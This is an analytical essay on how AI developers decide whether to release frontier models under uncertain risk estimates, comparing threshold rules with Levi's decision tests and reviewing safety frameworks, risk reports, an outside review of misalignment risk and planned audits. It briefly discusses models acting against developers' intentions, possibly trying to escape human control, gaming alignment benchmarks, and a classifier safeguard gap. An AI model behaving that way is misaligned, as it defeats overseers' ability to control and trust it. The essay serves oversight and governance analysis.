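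### Safety margins in Europe and at Google DeepMind

The European Union's AI Act puts legal obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Companies can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The European Commission says the code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

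*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks a company to define tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and to explain which tiers it would accept. When the company compares a model with these tiers, it must add a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and people getting around safeguards. The company chooses the margin and must justify it. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must act before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards or restricting the release.

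A margin can have the same effect as using the top of a range. Suppose a company's best estimate of p is 0.12 and it accepts anything up to 0.2. The model passes without a margin but fails with a margin of 0.1, because 0.22 is over the limit. If the margin always equals the distance from the best estimate to the top of the credal set, the company will make the same decisions as one that looks only at the top. A fixed margin would be easier to check, but better tests would not reduce it. (The tiers in the Code are levels of ability rather than probabilities, so this is a simplified version.)

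Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks without additional safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies safeguards before a model reaches these levels, which leaves a margin, and that it runs early-warning tests and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 of the framework, dated April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in certain areas.

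*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers the tracked levels and a stricter security standard improvements. But it finds the new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. This is a particular problem for a margin, because a company required to act early can comply by deciding for itself what counts as early.

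### A threshold is not a tie-break

Anthropic's default for Opus 4 is the clearest version of the rule. Translated into probabilities, it tells the developer to restrict the release or add safeguards if

the largest p in the credal set > t,

where t is the threshold. The largest p is called the upper probability of D. The developer doesn't need to know the bottom of the range or the payoffs.

Suppose the forecasts in the running example put p between 0.02 and 0.25, and the developer's policy requires a restricted release if p could be above 0.2. The developer must then restrict the release. But releasing now is worth at least 5 throughout this range, while the restricted release is worth 1.5 and waiting is worth at most 1.25. Only releasing now is E-admissible, so a developer following Levi's tests would release now without considering security. A developer using maximin or minimax regret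 would also release now.

| Range for p | Rule with a threshold of 0.2 | Levi's tests, with security as lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.15 | Release now | Release now |
| 0.02 to 0.25 | Restricted release | Release now |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | Restricted release | Wait |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | Restricted release | Wait |

In the second row, the threshold rule rejects the option that is best under every forecast in the set, which a tie-break can never do. In the last row, the rule is too lenient because it allows a restricted release when waiting is better at every p from 0.45 to 0.6. A developer could fix this leniency by adding a higher threshold above which it may not release at all. Anthropic's safety levels are somewhat similar, because each level requires stronger protections than the one below.

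The rule may still be justified if the developer's payoffs leave out harm to other people. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model causes outsiders a loss of 22.5 in addition to the developer's loss of 10. The total expected utility of releasing now is then 10 − 42.5p, which equals the restricted release's 1.5 at p = 0.2. Both options are now E-admissible when p ranges from 0.02 to 0.25. Over that range, the lowest expected utility is −0.625 for releasing now and 1.5 for the restricted release, so Levi's tests also select the restricted release.

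The threshold rule and cautious tie-breaking agree here because the threshold is the probability at which the two options are equally good. A regulator could therefore use a threshold to make a developer act as if it would suffer all the harm from a disaster. But if the developer's payoffs already include that harm, setting a low threshold counts it twice.

A regulator may also distrust the developer's estimates. With the original payoffs, the restricted release is better than releasing now only if p is above 0.425. A threshold of 0.2 makes sense if the true upper probability could be a little more than twice the developer's figure. This is plausible because forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and a developer that wants to release has a reason to leave out high forecasts. Unlike the argument from harm to outsiders, this one should weaken as a developer builds a record of accurate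 estimates.

Finally, a threshold is easy to check. An auditor needs only the upper probability and t, whereas Levi's tests would require her to examine the payoffs, including commercial benefits that the developer may exaggerate. But the threshold rule ignores how much benefit is lost by restricting a release. In the range from 0.02 to 0.25, the developer gives up between 3.5 and 8.1 in expected utility, and it would have to restrict the release even if the model's benefits were ten times as large.

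Caution can be much less burdensome if the developer only has to add safeguards. Anthropic still offered Opus 4 to the public. Its main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, AI systems that monitor users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic expected the classifiers to raise computing costs moderately and sometimes block legitimate questions.

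Suppose that releasing with extra safeguards is worth 9 without D and −2 with D, where D is still help that the old safeguards would not stop. Its expected utility is 9 − 11p, which is higher than that of an ordinary release whenever p is above about 0.11. The range from 0.02 to 0.25 includes values on both sides of that threshold, so expected utility alone does not settle the choice. Levi's tests select the release with extra safeguards because its minimum expected utility is higher, at 6.25 compared with 5. This is probably the best defence of the decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. Safeguards that sacrifice little value can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely, whereas withholding a model is justified only if the danger is more likely or the harm much greater.

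### When tests can't rule anything out

A developer that adds safeguards unless its tests rule out a danger will add them to every model once the tests can no longer rule anything out. Tests had begun to reach that point by 2026. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not use the results to put an upper limit on its abilities.

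METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success. The results also fitted the existing trend, and Anthropic shared a small amount of further evidence that supported the same conclusion. These reasons are sensible, but none of them is a failed test. A developer that requires a model to fail a test before ruling out an ability would have to apply its strongest safeguards here, while one that accepts trends and expert judgement would not.

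A developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because models had reached the top of its best tests. A developer may have good reasons to redefine a threshold it can no longer test for, but if it does so after seeing a model's results, the old threshold never really constrained it.

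The August report covers models up to 15 July, when Anthropic was using its most capable model only inside the company. Withholding a model from customers doesn't remove every risk. The report considers catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, more likely to come from use inside Anthropic than from customers' use. In the running example, the restricted release has a value of 1.5 whether or not D holds. That may be realistic if the danger is misuse by strangers, but not if the danger comes from the model itself and the developer's own staff are its heaviest users.

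A developer can also restrict a particular ability instead of a whole model. Under ASL-3, Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain classifier blocks on Claude, for purposes such as legitimate scientific work. It first checks their identity, security and record of following its rules. It continues to monitor them and can restore the blocks.

All of this depends on the safeguards working. In the earlier model p = c × s, c is the chance that the AI can give dangerous help, from 0.2 to 0.75, and s is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. If better safeguards reduce s from 0.5–0.8 to 0.1–0.2, the range for p falls from 0.1–0.6 to 0.02–0.15, and releasing now is best across that whole range. But ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and raised its rating of one chemical and biological risk as a result. If a gap like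 this returned s to its old range, p could again be as high as 0.6, and a developer that hadn't noticed the gap would have no reason to reopen its decision. A policy that relies on safeguards therefore needs regular checks that they are running, as well as tests of the model.

### METR's review of a low-risk finding

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this finding for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

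Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

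These conclusions are compatible, because the best guess can be that a risk is low even when a higher risk can't be ruled out. But they would lead to different decisions. For Opus 4, Anthropic by default had to show that the danger was absent. If it applied the same default to misalignment, the reviewers' doubts would be enough to require stronger protections. If it only had to show that the risk was probably low, it could continue as before.

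The doubt about detection is the more serious criticism, because it reduces the value of a low rating. Suppose a model has a 5% to 30% chance of posing a high risk before the assessment, and the assessment never raises a false alarm. If the assessment misses 70% of high risks, a finding of "low" reduces the range only to about 4–23%. If it misses 10%, the range falls to about 0.5–4%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer should publish how often its methods catch problems that staff have planted.

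Anthropic's wording makes it hard to determine the top of its risk range. Anthropic argues, among other things, that severe misalignment that shows up everywhere and that it has missed is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" means at most 10% and "somewhat likely" means at least 50%, the chance of unmitigated harm by this route could be as high as 5%. If the phrases mean at most 2% and at least 70%, it is no higher than 0.6%. A reader who wants to compare the risk with a threshold can't tell which reading is closer to what Anthropic meant.

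Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during the publication process. METR had much better access for its November study of research acceleration. Anthropic made heavy redactions there, which it said removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. The public could therefore check less of the evidence in the November study, even though METR had better access for it.

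### Auditors from December 2026

More outside reviews should follow. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump in September covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists all the dates the White House published on 3 December for carrying out the agreement.

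By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should monitor model alignment in critical areas and prevent models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.

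Stan points out that the companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The five commitments also don't say what a company must do if its tests are inconclusive. Two companies could comply fully even if one added safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out a danger and the other waited for proof of the danger. An auditor could report whether each company had followed its own policy, but not which policy was better.

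Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors have what they need to assess risk. She writes that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after misalignment incidents, so the companies themselves treat the problem as urgent.

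Her objection is strong against an audit that tries to certify a model as safe. In a narrower audit, an auditor could check that a developer applied the decision rule it had announced to the estimates it had, without waiting for the science.

### What a developer would have to publish

Without more detail, no one can check a claim that a developer "chose caution because the evidence was unclear". The evidence may have settled the choice, or the developer may have picked whichever measure of security favoured the option it wanted. To apply Levi's tests, an outsider would need at least the following.

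| What to publish | In the running example | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| The forecasts that count, and the reasons for excluding others | p from 0.1 to 0.6 | Whether the developer left out inconvenient forecasters |
| The options it could really carry out | Release now, wait, restricted release | Whether a missing or unrealistic option changed the result |
| The probability at which each pair of options is equally good | 0.4, 0.425 and 0.3 | Which options are E-admissible |
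| The measure of security and each option's level | Lowest expected utility: −2 for releasing now, 0.5 for waiting | Whether the chosen option is the more secure |
| Earlier decisions about the same model, and evidence received since | First review, so none | Whether any one probability supports the whole series |

With the third row, the developer can keep its payoffs secret. An outsider who knows these three probabilities, and which option is better above and below each one, can work out that the restricted release is never best. The forecasts lie on both sides of 0.4, so they don't determine which of the other two options is better.

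The outsider would still have to trust that the developer set the payoffs behind the three probabilities honestly. An external auditor could inspect the payoffs in confidence and report whether they support the published figures. The auditor would need the right METR had to say when a conclusion depends on something the developer has withheld. Payoffs for harm to the public also depend on values, so an auditor can check that the developer used the weights it announced but not whether those weights are right.

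The developer should settle everything in the table except the forecasts before it sees the test results, and give the auditor a dated copy. Otherwise it could switch its decision rule from lowest expected utility to worst payoff, or add a rival's possible release to the list of cases, once it knew which change would give the answer it preferred.

A developer that uses a threshold has much less to publish. It needs to give the upper probability, how it arrived at that figure, the threshold, and the date it set the threshold. If the upper probability is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.2, anyone can see that the policy required a restricted release, but they can't tell from those numbers whether the benefits of the restriction outweighed its drawbacks.
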